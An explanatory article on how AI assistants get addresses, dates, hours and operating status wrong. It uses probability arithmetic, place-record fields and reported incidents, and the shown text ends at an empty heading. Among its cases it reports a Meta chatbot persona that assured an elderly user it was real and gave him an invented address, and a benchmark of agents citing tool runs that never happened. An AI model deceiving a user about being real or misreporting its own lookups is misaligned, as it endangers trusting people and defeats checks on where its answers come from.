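# How AI assistants should handle addresses, dates and opening hours they have not verified

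## What a "where and when" answer claims

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. People now ask assistants questions they once looked up in a phone book, a timetable or a map, such as where the clinic is, when the museum closes or which evening the market runs. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*.

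Logistics details are the facts someone needs in order to turn up: that a place or event exists, its address, date and hours, whether it is operating, and the conditions of entry. The responsible source for each detail is the body that sets it and has to correct it when it changes, such as a venue for its hours, a transport operator for its timetable, or an election office for its polling places. Everyone else is repeating what that body decided. A web page, listing, message or model memory is an unverified source until someone checks its claim against the responsible source, and an assistant often has nothing better to go on.

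In an invented example, a user asks an assistant on a Thursday where the Riverside night market is "this Saturday" and when it opens. The assistant finds an undated blog post that gives the opening time as 17:00 and a directory listing that gives it as 18:00. It has not opened the organiser's own page. Suppose it replies, "It is at the pier, Saturday from five."

### Seven claims in one sentence

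Seven separate things have to be true for the user's evening to go well, though that reply is short enough to pass for a single fact.

1. The market exists. The user's question took this for granted, and so does the reply.
2. It is the market the user means. More than one town has a Riverside, and one town can have two night markets.
3. The address is right.
4. The date is right. "This Saturday", on a Thursday, is two days away, and the market has to run on that day and not, say, on the first Saturday of the month.
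5. The hours apply on that date. Five o'clock might be the summer opening time, or last year's.
6. The market is operating, which it will not be if the organiser has cancelled for high winds or closed for the season.
7. The user can get in and get back. Tickets, age limits, step-free access and the time of the last bus all belong here.

The user unintentionally supplied the first of these claims, and an assistant that simply gives the address has accepted it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. "Where is the market this Saturday?" has an unsupported premise if nobody has established that there is a market this Saturday.

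There is some evidence that models get these claims wrong separately. *FactNet* (2026), a paper on a large multilingual database of facts, tests language models on 2,000 facts, divided equally among times, relations, quantities and geography. Of the wrong answers, 34% confused one entity with another, often a related one with a similar name. Another 28% substituted one date for another, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and 24% had a distorted value, such as a wrong number in the right units. Models can make the same kinds of mistake about night markets, by giving the wrong market, Saturday or hour, but the percentages do not carry over because the test used encyclopedic facts rather than opening hours.

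Some of the claims also depend on information that isn't in the question. In *ATLAS-Bench*, a test of AI agents that search for local places, Zhang, Lang and colleagues (2026) point out that "nearby" and "open now" have no definite meaning until the agent has a location and a time, so their test supplies both with each query. Similarly, "this Saturday" doesn't identify a particular day without Thursday's date.

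Counting the correct claims in a reply is a poor way to judge it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a restaurant that is nearby, open now, has parking and must be quiet, and who would prefer it to be family-friendly and cost around ¥60 a head. A noisy restaurant at the right price and a quiet one at ¥80 can each meet five of the six criteria. Only the quiet one is acceptable, provided the agent discloses the price, because quiet was mandatory and the price was a preference. Nearly every logistics detail is mandatory. For example, a user who has the right market, pier and date but the wrong month's opening hours still finds the stalls closed.

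What matters, then, is the probability that all seven claims hold together. If each is 97% likely to be true, and the claims are independent of one another, that probability is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81.

If a reply makes seven independent claims, each 97% likely to be right, the whole reply is right about 81% of the time and contains an error about one time in five. In practice errors aren't independent and tend to cluster, since one stale page can supply both an old address and old hours. If the seven errors always occurred together, the whole reply would be right 97% of the time. If no two ever did, it would be right 79% of the time (100% − 7 × 3%). So 81% is near the low end of the possible range, though it is exact if each 97% is the chance that a claim is right given that the earlier ones are. For the whole reply to be 97% likely to be right under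 independence, each claim would need to be about 99.6% likely.

The claims are rarely equally doubtful, and the arithmetic is more instructive when they are not. Let six of them stand at 99% and the opening time at 60%, which is generous for a choice between two sources that disagree. The whole reply is then about 56% likely to be right. Making the address completely certain lifts that to 57%. Settling the opening time to 99% lifts it to 93%. Nearly all the value of checking lies in the one weak claim, so an assistant has to know which claim that is. (All this assumes that the percentages are honest. Whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right is the problem of calibration.)

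### How an assistant comes by the details

An assistant can get an address or opening time from its training, a web search, a database of places, or the user.

An assistant always has its training as a source. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of systems that fetch documents for a model to use, represents the plain model as P_θ(y | x) = Decoder(x; θ), where x is the question, y is the answer, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. The answer depends only on the question and the parameters. If the market moved from the square to the pier after training ended, the answer can't reflect the move. The parameters also don't record which page or year a given phrase came from. This matters little for a cathedral's address, but the model can at best extrapolate this Saturday's opening time from earlier Saturdays.

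With retrieval, the system gives the model the text of a document d along with the question x, so the model now produces an answer y conditional on both, written P(y | x, d). The answer can be more recent than the training data, but it is only as current as the document.

Web search is the most familiar form of this. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after seeing the first results. It can estimate the user's general location from their internet address, so a request from the San Francisco area for good restaurants "near me" may become "top restaurants San Francisco". A VPN, which routes a connection through another place, can make this estimate wrong, and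 saved information about the user can also affect the query. For the night market, rewriting the query can substitute one Riverside for another before the assistant has read any pages. OpenAI warns that search results and citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and advises users to open the cited source and check when it was published. Fortune (2024) recalled that a July 2024 demonstration of OpenAI's search product gave the wrong dates for a festival.

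A place database is more orderly, consisting of place records, which are entries with a fixed set of fields. Zhang and colleagues used records with fields for category, address, rating, average spending, opening hours, facilities and operating status. The sample list in Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* also includes distance, payment options and how busy a place tends to be.

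Google explains to developers how its Gemini models use such records. When a user asks a question involving location, the model calls a Maps tool, passing along the user's coordinates if the developer has supplied them. The tool searches a database of more than 250 million places and returns details such as addresses, hours and reviews, which the model uses to write its reply. The reply comes with data linking parts of the text to particular place records, and Google requires developers to show these sources directly after the text they support. The tool is off by default, so two applications built on the same model may answer the same question from different material. Google warns that the information may differ from actual conditions.

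Even the link between a sentence and its record needs to be checked. In Google's own sample output, a sentence describing an American restaurant called CanteenM as "open 24 hours" links to a record titled "Heaven on 7th Marketplace". One may be inside the other, but a user could not tell from the sample.

Place records are also better suited to places than to events. Google's example, reported by The Decoder, is a question about live music on Beale Street. Maps supplies the venues' business hours, and web search supplies the concert times. A model can easily give one in place of the other. A record for the Riverside pier might correctly show that the pier opens at eight in the morning without showing when the market starts.

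Businesses can sometimes enter their own details in the database an assistant uses. In November 2026 OpenAI began to let companies claim a profile in ChatGPT. Verified companies get a blue check and can update their own details, according to *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* tells owners that ChatGPT may use this information to answer customers' questions. Customers can then get opening hours supplied by the business itself, as long as it keeps its profile current. Profiles that software assembles from other sources can be badly out of date. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* describes one that showed a building the writer's company had occupied some 20 years earlier, at a different address.

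Finally, the user may supply the material, such as a photograph of a poster, a forwarded message or a ticket. The assistant then has only the information in it, and posters often leave out the year.

An AI model can misstate opening hours even when it has been given the correct ones. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case in which two models had to describe a restaurant in Santa Barbara from its place record, using only the data provided and making nothing up. According to the record, the restaurant was closed on Mondays, opened from 17:00 to 22:00 on Fridays and Saturdays, and closed an hour earlier on the other days. Llama-2-7B wrote that it was open Monday through Sunday from 17:00 to 22:00, and Mistral-7B wrote that it was open Monday to Sunday from 5 pm to midnight. Both are small models from 2023, and a single case does not show how often current models make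 this mistake. But it is a natural mistake, since the record's entry for Monday was "0:0-0:0" and a model can easily turn a week with one unusual day into a regular one.

Neither of those sentences looks wrong. A model writes "Saturday from five" in the same assured tone whether the five came from the organiser's page, an old blog post or no page at all. A reply can also mention a lookup that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,800 agent responses, 1,200 of them with deliberately planted errors. Some of these refer to a tool that the agent never ran, and others give a different number of results from the number the tool returned. Because the researchers planted these errors, the benchmark cannot show how common they are in ordinary use, but it does show that the wording alone will not reveal where a detail came from. Checking that requires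 something outside the sentence, such as a link the user can open or a log of what the software did.

### Four ways to respond

Back on Thursday, with two times that disagree and a page it has not opened, the assistant has four possible responses.

- It can state the detail plainly: "The night market opens at 18:00 on Saturday."
- It can hedge, which means giving the detail in words that tell the user how uncertain it is and, at best, which part is uncertain and why: "A directory lists 18:00, but an undated blog post has 17:00, so I'm not sure of the opening time."
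- It can verify first: "I'll check the organiser's page before I give you a time."
- It can decline, with a referral to the responsible source ("I can't confirm Saturday's hours, but the organiser can") or without one ("I can't help with opening hours").

Verification here means obtaining new evidence before the user acts, so a model that only rereads its own draft has not verified it. Opening the organiser's page would count, as would a telephone call, which is now a realistic option. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* that Ask Maps is starting to call local businesses on customers' behalf. If a check finds nothing, for example because the organiser's page is blank, the assistant still has to choose between hedging and declining.

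A negative answer, such as "There is no night market this Saturday", is a statement about the first of the seven claims and needs evidence as much as an address does. It is not a refusal, though it is easy to mistake for one. Zhang and colleagues' test includes 196 queries, out of 1,200, whose mandatory requirements conflict. The correct response to these is to report that no place qualifies.

An assistant can refer the user to the organiser and still give the time listed in the directory. It can also express different levels of certainty within one reply, since some claims are more doubtful than others. If the location is well established but the opening time is not, the assistant can say, "The market is at the pier. I've found two opening times for Saturday, 17:00 and 18:00, and I haven't yet checked with the organiser."

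## Cases in which people were sent to the wrong place or at the wrong time

A wrong answer about where to go or when to be there usually leads to a wasted trip, which few people report to a newspaper. The press did cover some cases from 2025 and 2026. In a few, the place did not exist, and in others it was real but the date, hours or operating status was wrong.

### Places that did not exist

In July 2025 the Australian tour operator Tasmania Tours had an article on its website titled "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026". It listed "Weldborough Hot Springs", supposedly a forest retreat in the north-east of the island. Weldborough is a former tin-mining village with 33 permanent residents and no hot springs. Saueurs reports in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* that the article also listed the real thermal springs at Hastings, so a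 reader who looked up that entry would have found nothing wrong.

The operator's owner, Scott Hennessey, said that an outside firm produced the company's marketing material and that the article went up while he was abroad and unable to review it as usual. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Our AI has messed up completely." AI software wrote the page, the company published it, and travellers trusted it as they would any tour operator's page. As far as anyone has reported, no assistant answered a traveller's question in this case.

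Accounts of how many people went looking for the Tasmanian hot springs, which an AI had made up, range from dozens to hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026) lists an Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) story of 21 January 2026 as the earliest known report. Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, told the ABC that "a lot of people" had been ringing and turning up in the last couple of months, as quoted by We Are Explorers. She also described a group of 24 drivers from the mainland who had made a detour to find the springs. She later told CNN that she was getting about five calls a day and at least two or three arrivals. The New Daily's *Tourists flock to Tasmanian hot springs, only to find an AI hallucination* (2026) then said that "hundreds" were "reportedly" coming. It used the same CNN quotations and gave no count to support the number. A later CNN travel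 article, carried by KRDO, repeated the claim without "reportedly".

Two or three arrivals a day for two months would be 120 to 180 people, so "hundreds" could be true. But Probert was estimating, and she said the inquiries had begun with only a couple of calls. Her account directly supports "dozens", since one party alone had 24 people. The visitors lost time on a detour to a very cold river. The tour company told CNN that online abuse and damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying".

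The evidence is weaker in the case of the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in Peru. In September 2025 the BBC reported that Miguel Ángel Góngora Meza, who runs a trekking company, had overheard two tourists in a country town planning to hike there on their own. He saw their itinerary, which AI had apparently generated, and told them there was no such canyon. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1636* (2026), one of them had paid nearly $160 to get to a rural road near Mollepata, with no guide and no real destination.

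Accounts differ on how far the two tourists got. In Saueurs's retelling, the guide stopped them from continuing. A summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* says tourists were "stranded in remote areas", but software wrote that summary, and the guide's story doesn't support the word "stranded". It is also unclear which chatbot was involved. The database names OpenAI and ChatGPT only as "alleged", alongside chatbots in general. Of the four reports it lists, one is a Portuguese version of the BBC's article and another comes from Góngora Meza's own company, so the coverage relies largely on one witness. If his account is right, the AI supplied a destination that did not exist, and the tourists lost money but came to no harm because he happened to overhear them.

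AI-generated video, like text, can send people to places that do not exist. The database also lists a case from June 2025 in which an elderly Malaysian couple travelled to a non-existent cable car, reportedly after watching an AI-generated video about it.

### A festival in the wrong year and birds out of season

On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches and many private cars arrived in Jurilovca, a commune in Romania's Danube Delta, for a Lipovan fish soup festival that was not taking place. Sîrbu (2026), in *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI*, traces the mistake to the start of the summer, when travel agencies began to advertise excursions. Their posters gave different dates, from late August to mid-September, and no agency had asked the town hall, which organises the festival. When the town hall demanded that they withdraw the offers, some apologised, but a few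 insisted that the festival was on, saying they had seen it on the internet. Some also cited AI, according to Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026).

Many visitors said they had checked with ChatGPT, which gave the dates as 4–5 September. The town hall then asked ChatGPT and got the same answer. This check by the official source makes the case better documented than most, although the account of it comes from the mayor, Eugen Ion.

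The festival did take place in earlier years. It began in 2009 as a gathering of about 200 people, Népszava reports, and by 2023 the cooks were making 50,000 portions in 55 cauldrons. Any system that extrapolated from those years, or read the agencies' posters, would have concluded that there was a festival around September. There was less evidence against it. Sîrbu writes that the town hall had announced that there would be no festival in 2026, but the mayor argued that none was taking place because the town hall had not announced one. People who follow the town hall's pages can notice that no festival has been announced, but this is hard to find out through a web search.

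ChatGPT misled the people who tried to check whether the festival was on, though it did not start the error, and some of the coaches would probably have come anyway because the agencies had already sold the seats. The user in the night market example assumes the event is on, but these people asked, and ChatGPT wrongly said yes and gave a date. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026) reports that the visitors had paid for a trip to an event that did not take place that year, though they did stay in Jurilovca.

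*Woman Calls Police on Herself* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that an Alaska woman poached three Wilson's snipes, which are small wading birds, and then called the police on herself. She says that a misleading AI Overview, one of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, led her to hunt out of season. Her word is the only evidence for this, but she had little to gain by reporting herself.

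### The last ropeway down

The BBC's 2025 report described two travellers who used ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike up Mount Misen in Japan. ChatGPT wrongly gave 17:30 as the time of the last ropeway down, and they were stuck at the top in the dark.

The mountain and the ropeway were both real, and the couple reached the summit as planned. But the 17:30 ropeway time was wrong, and they were relying on it late in the day, when they had no time left to change their plan. Had they wanted to come down at lunchtime, the same error would not have affected them, and they might never have noticed it. It is unclear from the travellers' account whether 17:30 came from an old timetable, another season's timetable or no source at all. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because an assistant that had found an out-of-date timetable needed a newer page, while one that had found nothing should not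 have given a time.

### Open, closed, safe

Operating status can change faster than other logistics details, and an assistant's answers about it can change even faster. On 29 July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami warnings around the ocean, including one issued for Hawaii at 2.43pm local time. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the Hawaii warning at 3.23pm, and added, "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe." The warning stayed in force until after 10.30pm, when the centre downgraded it to an advisory, and the waves arrived that evening. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* reports that Grok repeated the false cancellation to several users.

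Four minutes after the post about 3.23pm, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and the warning was active. A tester who had asked only at that moment would have found no error. The false answer also looked better sourced than a vague one because it named the right authority, an exact time and a reason.

Users complained about Google's AI Overviews during the same emergency, although one critic had made the summary appear by adding "+ai" to the search. Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it now showed a dedicated alert for tsunami searches. The danger passed without major damage, and The Star identifies nobody who stayed on the coast because of a chatbot. The recorded harm was confusion, although the potential harm was much greater than in any of the travel cases.

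False reports of closure can also harm businesses. In July 2026 a Google AI Overview stated that Anna Mae's, a restaurant and bakery in Millbank, Ontario, would close for good on 31 July, a date given in MediaPost's *Bakery Owner Panicked After AI Overview Hung A Closing Sign* (2026). CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery 'panicked'* (2026) reports that Google's system had confused it with a bakery of the same name in Illinois. The same sort of confusion accounted for the largest share of wrong answers in the FactNet test.

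Cleveland Magazine's *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* reported in September 2026 that another AI Overview had described the Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, as permanently closed when it was open. In both cases the business contradicted the summary, so there is little doubt about the error. The harm is much harder to establish. Unlike customers who drive to a closed shop, those who stay home because they read that an open shop had closed don't find out that the answer was wrong, so they don't complain.

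### A plan that did not fit the mountain

Three men from Roseville, California, spent the night of 30 August 2026 stranded in a canyon on Mount Shasta, and Forest Service climbing rangers reached them the next morning. They told the Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and for what to pack. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes the office's statement that Gemini had advised "far less food and water than their group required". (This is the American ABC, which has no connection with the Australian broadcaster.)

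The timetable of the climb suggests other causes as well. The men, whom the sheriff's office called novices, planned an eight-hour ascent and left their camp at 8,400 feet at 3am on the Sunday. They reached the 14,179-foot summit sixteen hours later, at 7pm. The office says climbers should turn back by noon. The men came down in the dark, telephoned for directions, and strayed off the route into Mud Creek Canyon. One of them fell and injured his knee.

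According to the sheriff's office, Gemini gave the men a packing list that was too short. The office does not attribute the late summit or the wrong turn to Gemini. A packing list suited to an eight-hour climb would have run short on this trip anyway, and the office partly concedes this by adding that the shortage mattered "especially" once the ascent had become "a multi-day ordeal". The men might have turned back earlier if Gemini had stressed the noon deadline, or Gemini might have stressed it and the men ignored it. We cannot tell which without seeing the conversation. Tangermann (2026), in *Hikers Rescued After Using Google AI to Plan Disastrous Trip*, goes further than this evidence allows in writing that rangers had to rescue the men when the chatbot's advice "went horribly awry".

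The plan in this case did not suit the men carrying it out. None of the seven claims about a place and a time failed in the ordinary way, since the mountain was where the men expected it to be and was open. Tangermann recalls a similar rescue near Vancouver in 2025, when hikers who had consulted ChatGPT walked into snow in early May wearing trainers. Anne Hardy, an adjunct professor of tourism at Southern Cross University in Australia, told CNN that she had seen many AI suggestions for day walks that misjudged the length, the difficulty or the weather. An assistant can get the trailhead and opening date right and still send someone on a walk they should not attempt. The sheriff's office advised hikers to ring the local ranger station first, which is the responsible source for the route's condition.

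### An invitation from nobody

The death of Thongbue Wongbandue also involves an address but should be considered separately from these cases. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructs it from chat transcripts and interviews with his family. Wongbandue was 76 and lived in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. On Facebook Messenger he chatted with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. It flirted with him, proposed a meeting and, when he repeatedly asked whether it was real, assured him that it was. When he then asked where it lived, it gave him the address "123 Main Street, Apartment 404 NYC" and a door code.

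On the evening of 25 March 2025 he set off for the train with a suitcase. His wife and daughter had tried to talk him out of going, and his son had called the police, who said they could not stop him. He had travelled about two miles when he fell near a car park in New Brunswick, injuring his head and neck, and he died three days later.

In every other case, the error concerned an outside fact, such as a timetable, a warning or a town hall's decision, and someone could have corrected it. Here the system made up both the address and the reason for the journey. Wongbandue could not have called anyone to confirm the appointment, because there was no host. A correct address would not have helped either. Months later, the same persona invited a Reuters reporter to Blu33, a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. Checking the bar's address and hours would not have revealed that nobody would be waiting there.

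The chatbot did not directly cause the fall, and he never reached the address. His illness made him more vulnerable, and he was hurrying in the dark. But he was travelling because of the invitation, so it played a larger part in his death than Gemini did in the Mount Shasta rescue. The conversation began with a warning that messages were AI-generated and might be inaccurate, but the persona's first few texts pushed it off the screen. "AI" stayed visible in small type under the persona's name, near a blue check mark like those Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. According to an internal Meta document that Reuters saw, the company had no policy requiring information to be accurate. The document did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real or proposing to meet them.

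### Why collections of incidents give no error rate

It is tempting to count cases like these and conclude that assistants are often wrong, or, since there are so few, that they are rarely wrong. Neither conclusion follows. Let N be the number of where-and-when answers that assistants give in some period, p the share of them that are wrong, and r the share of wrong answers that end up as a database entry. The expected number of entries, K, is then

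K = N × p × r, so p = K / (N × r).

A database of these cases gives the number of entries, but not how many answers assistants gave or what share of wrong answers led to an entry. The error rate can't be calculated without both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database holds 10 entries and that assistants gave 100 million answers. If one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to an entry, 0.1% of the answers were wrong. If only one in a million does, 10% were wrong.

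The value of r also differs greatly between kinds of error. An error enters a database only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and tells a journalist, and an editor adds the report. Rescues and trips to hot springs that don't exist easily meet these conditions. Someone who reaches the Riverside pier at five, finds the stalls closed and waits an hour will not be in any database. Wrong opening hours could therefore be the most common error and still rarely appear in the databases. Cases in which people stayed away from a bookshop that was open will appear even less often.

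A single entry in the AI Incident Database can also cover several events, because a case with the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one is listed under it as a "variant". The Weldborough entry is one incident with one report attached, however many people drove there, while the entry on the Malaysian couple's cable car has ten reports. The number of reports mostly reflects editors' interest in a story, but it can understate even that, since CNN, Euronews and The New Daily also covered Weldborough.

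Dates in the collections can mislead anyone looking for a trend. The database dates the Weldborough case to 21 January 2026, the day of the first known report, although the page went up in July 2025. The date of the Peruvian encounter is unknown, so the entry uses the date of the earliest report, 29 September 2025. The editors created that entry on 13 August 2026. A graph of entries by month would partly reflect when journalists reported the cases and when editors added them.

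The categories assigned to these cases are no more reliable. Software classified the Weldborough case as false or misleading information, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025), on Wongbandue's death, has the machine-generated label "overreliance and unsafe use". A count of entries labelled as misinformation would miss the invented address in that case. The OECD's monitor lists the Peruvian case's harm type as "Physical (injury)", but its explanation mentions only a risk of injury.

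Hardy told CNN that empirical tourism research suggests that 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. Ralphs's report does not name the research, and even if the figure is right, it is the share of itineraries with at least one mistake, not the share of details that are wrong. If an itinerary has 20 details, each independently right with probability q, then it is free of mistakes with probability q²⁰. Setting that equal to 10% gives q ≈ 0.89, or about one wrong detail in nine. With 50 details, q ≈ 0.955, or about one in 22. The same 90% figure can therefore describe a fairly poor assistant or a considerably better one, depending on how long its itineraries are and what counts as a mistake.

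Measuring an error rate requires choosing the questions before seeing the answers, confirming the correct details with the sources responsible for them, and counting the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

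## How far a source of addresses and hours can be relied on

The visitors to Jurilovca had two sources for the festival, the travel agencies' posters and ChatGPT, and both supported a trip in early September. Such agreement is reassuring only if the sources got their information independently. If ChatGPT took its dates from web pages that repeated the posters, its answer added no evidence that the posters were right.

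Before relaying a detail, an assistant needs to know who is responsible for it, how recent the source is, whether that source is independent of the others, and how easily an outsider could tamper with it.

An organisation may be responsible for only some of the details on its website. The organiser of the Riverside night market sets the market's opening time, but the bus company sets the time of the last bus, so a bus time on the organiser's page is only a copy.

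The chance that a detail is still correct depends on what kind of detail it is as well as on the date of the page. If a detail changes at random, λ times a year on average, its chance of staying the same for t years is e^(−λt). If a market changes its hours every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and its site every twenty (λ = 0.05), then on a page that was right two years ago, the hours have an e^(−1) ≈ 37% chance of being unchanged, and the address an e^(−0.1) ≈ 90% chance.

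Some sources are much easier to tamper with than others. Anyone can post on a message board, whereas changing the organiser's website normally takes a password. The business profiles that OpenAI introduced in November have some protection. *How to claim your business in ChatGPT* (Komando, 2026) mentions an ID check for owners.

### When two sources disagree

Suppose a market organiser's page gives an opening time of 17:00 but hasn't been edited for two years, and a visitor wrote yesterday that last Saturday's stalls didn't open until 18:00. The assistant should use the page's address, which has probably not changed and which the review doesn't dispute. The review is a good reason to doubt the listed hours, but it isn't enough to establish a new opening time, because the visitor saw only one evening and rain might have delayed the stalls. The organiser may also have left the page unedited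 because the hours haven't changed. The assistant should ask the organiser if it can, and otherwise give both times and explain where each came from.

An assistant might never see a particular review. An older version of Google's service for supplying place records to developers includes at most five reviews in each record, according to its documentation, *Place Details (Legacy)*. Google sorts them by relevance unless the developer asks for the newest.

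A venue's own page can also contradict its map listing. Sometimes both are right because they describe different things. Google's *Help users discover more with new Places API updates* gives the example of a pharmacy that closes earlier than the shop it is in. Someone collecting a prescription who relies on the shop's hours could arrive after the pharmacy has closed.

If a venue's page and its listing disagree about the same hours, the page usually deserves more trust, because people outside the business can change the listing. A listing with special hours for the date in question is an exception, because the venue may have entered its Christmas hours there without updating its website.

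### What a place record can hold

Google's records have separate fields for several things that a short answer tends to merge.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `opening_hours` | The regular weekly hours |
| `current_opening_hours` | Hours for the next seven days, with a mark on any day that has exceptional hours |
| `secondary_opening_hours` | Hours for one service, such as a drive-through, over the same seven days |
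| `business_status` | Operational, temporarily closed or permanently closed |
| `movedPlace` | The new location of a place that has moved |
| `openingDate` | The expected opening date of a business that has yet to open |

The last two are recent. Google's *Places API (New) release notes* date `movedPlace` to October 2025 and `openingDate` to March 2026.

The seven days include the day of the request, so a lookup on Thursday covers this Saturday but not the Saturday after, for which the assistant has only the regular hours. Even within the seven days, if a public holiday isn't marked as having exceptional hours, the shop may be keeping its normal hours, or nobody may have entered the holiday ones.

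A missing status is also easy to misread. According to Google's *Temporary closures now available in the Places API*, Google omits `business_status` when it doesn't know whether a business is operating, so software that treats the missing field as "open" makes a claim that Google's data doesn't support.

Businesses can publish similar details on their own websites with Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling facts so that software can read them. Its `OpeningHoursSpecification` has fields for opening and closing times, days of the week, and the first and last dates on which the hours apply (`validFrom` and `validThrough`). If the closing time is earlier than the opening time, as for a night market open from 18:00 to 01:00, software should assume that the place closes the next day. A separate property, `specialOpeningHoursSpecification`, overrides the general hours.

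The documentation's example is a shop called Middle of Nowhere Foods, open daily from 9:00 to 14:00. On 24 and 25 December 2013 it closes at 11:00, and on 1 January 2014 it opens only at noon. An assistant that read only the general hours could send a customer there at midday on Christmas Eve, an hour after closing. Someone reading the page today could tell from the dates that the holiday hours have expired, but the general hours have no end date and would look as current as they did in 2013.

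None of these fields shows when anybody last confirmed the hours. `validThrough` gives the last day on which a schedule applies, but someone might have entered that date a year ago and changed their plans since. Google does show when some prices were confirmed, and its help page on local listings describes a label reading "Confirmed by business X days ago". In June 2026 it also began to show some business owners the source and date of details it had collected about them, according to PinMeTo (2026), which sells software for managing listings. But *Place Details (Legacy)* lists no confirmation date for opening hours, so an assistant using that service can't tell from it how old the hours are.

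### How a record changes and spreads

Google compiles its listings from crawled web pages, data licensed from other companies, contributions from users and owners, and its own contact with businesses. PinMeTo reports that this contact includes automated calls, texts and WhatsApp messages to a business's verified phone number. An employee who answers one of these calls can change what Google records about a shop without head office knowing.

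When a user suggests a change, Google may give the owner four days to accept or reject it. If the owner doesn't respond, Google may publish the change automatically, provided that other public information, such as the business's website, supports it. Google can also apply a user's edit without prior review if its policies require the change. If a chain manages its branches by spreadsheet, uploading the correct hours again may not undo a change Google has made to them, because Google ignores a field whose value hasn't changed since the last upload.

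Google also checks the changes that owners make to their business profiles. Search Engine Land's *What to do when Google changes your GBP information* lists the business's own site, outside directories and users' contributions among the sources Google compares those changes with. This makes it harder for an impostor to take over a profile. It could also delay an honest correction, since directories still show the old hours on the day a shop changes them.

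Google Maps listings also appear on other websites through Google's embeddable widgets and its mapping service for developers. An assistant that finds the same hours on Google Maps, a hotel's website and a city guide may have found three copies of the same record.

Conversely, a correction may reach some records and not others. *Thanksgiving hours* (2026), a blog post by the software company RecoRadar, relays an account from a business with eight locations. In December 2025, Google and Bing had the right holiday hours for one of its shops, but Apple Maps did not, and a customer arrived to find it closed. The account comes from a single Reddit post, but it shows why correcting one listing is not enough.

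### What a second listing is worth

Back in Riverside, the blog post gives 17:00 and the directory gives 18:00. Suppose the assistant finds a second directory that also gives 18:00. Whether this should change its mind depends on where the second directory got the time, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

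Assume that the market opens at either 17:00 or 18:00, that both were equally likely at the outset, and that each listing is right 80% of the time. The blog post and the first directory cancel out. The odds of 18:00 against 17:00 are

1 × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 1,

which is a probability of 50%.

If the second directory's staff checked the time themselves, they had an 80% chance of listing 18:00 if that is correct and a 20% chance if it is not. The odds of an 18:00 opening rise from 1 to 1 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4, which is a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

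If they copied the first directory, they would have listed 18:00 whatever the true time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 1 = 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

An assistant usually can't be sure which of these happened. Let c be the probability that the second listing is a copy. The likelihood ratio is then

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c)).

With c = 0.5, this comes to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the probability of 18:00 is 60%. With c = 0.9, the probability is about 52%.

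The gap widens as listings accumulate. If five independent directories list 18:00 and one blog post lists 17:00, the odds for 18:00 are 4⁵ / 4 = 256, or a probability of 99.6%. If four of the directories copied the fifth, the probability is still 50%, but an assistant that counts directories would be nearly certain of 18:00.

Directories can also share an error without copying each other. If the market opened at 18:00 last year but has since changed its hours, two directories that each recorded the old time correctly are now both wrong. Using Bayes' rule as above requires the mistakes to be independent, which separate research doesn't guarantee if all of it is old. Some copying is detectable, for instance when several listings have the same misspelt street name or odd sentence.

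Checking the organiser's page is a better use of the assistant's time. If a current page from the organiser is right 98% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.02 = 49, and finding 18:00 listed there would raise the probability of an 18:00 opening from 50% to 98%. The assistant would need three independent directories to do better.

### Planted details and machine-written pages

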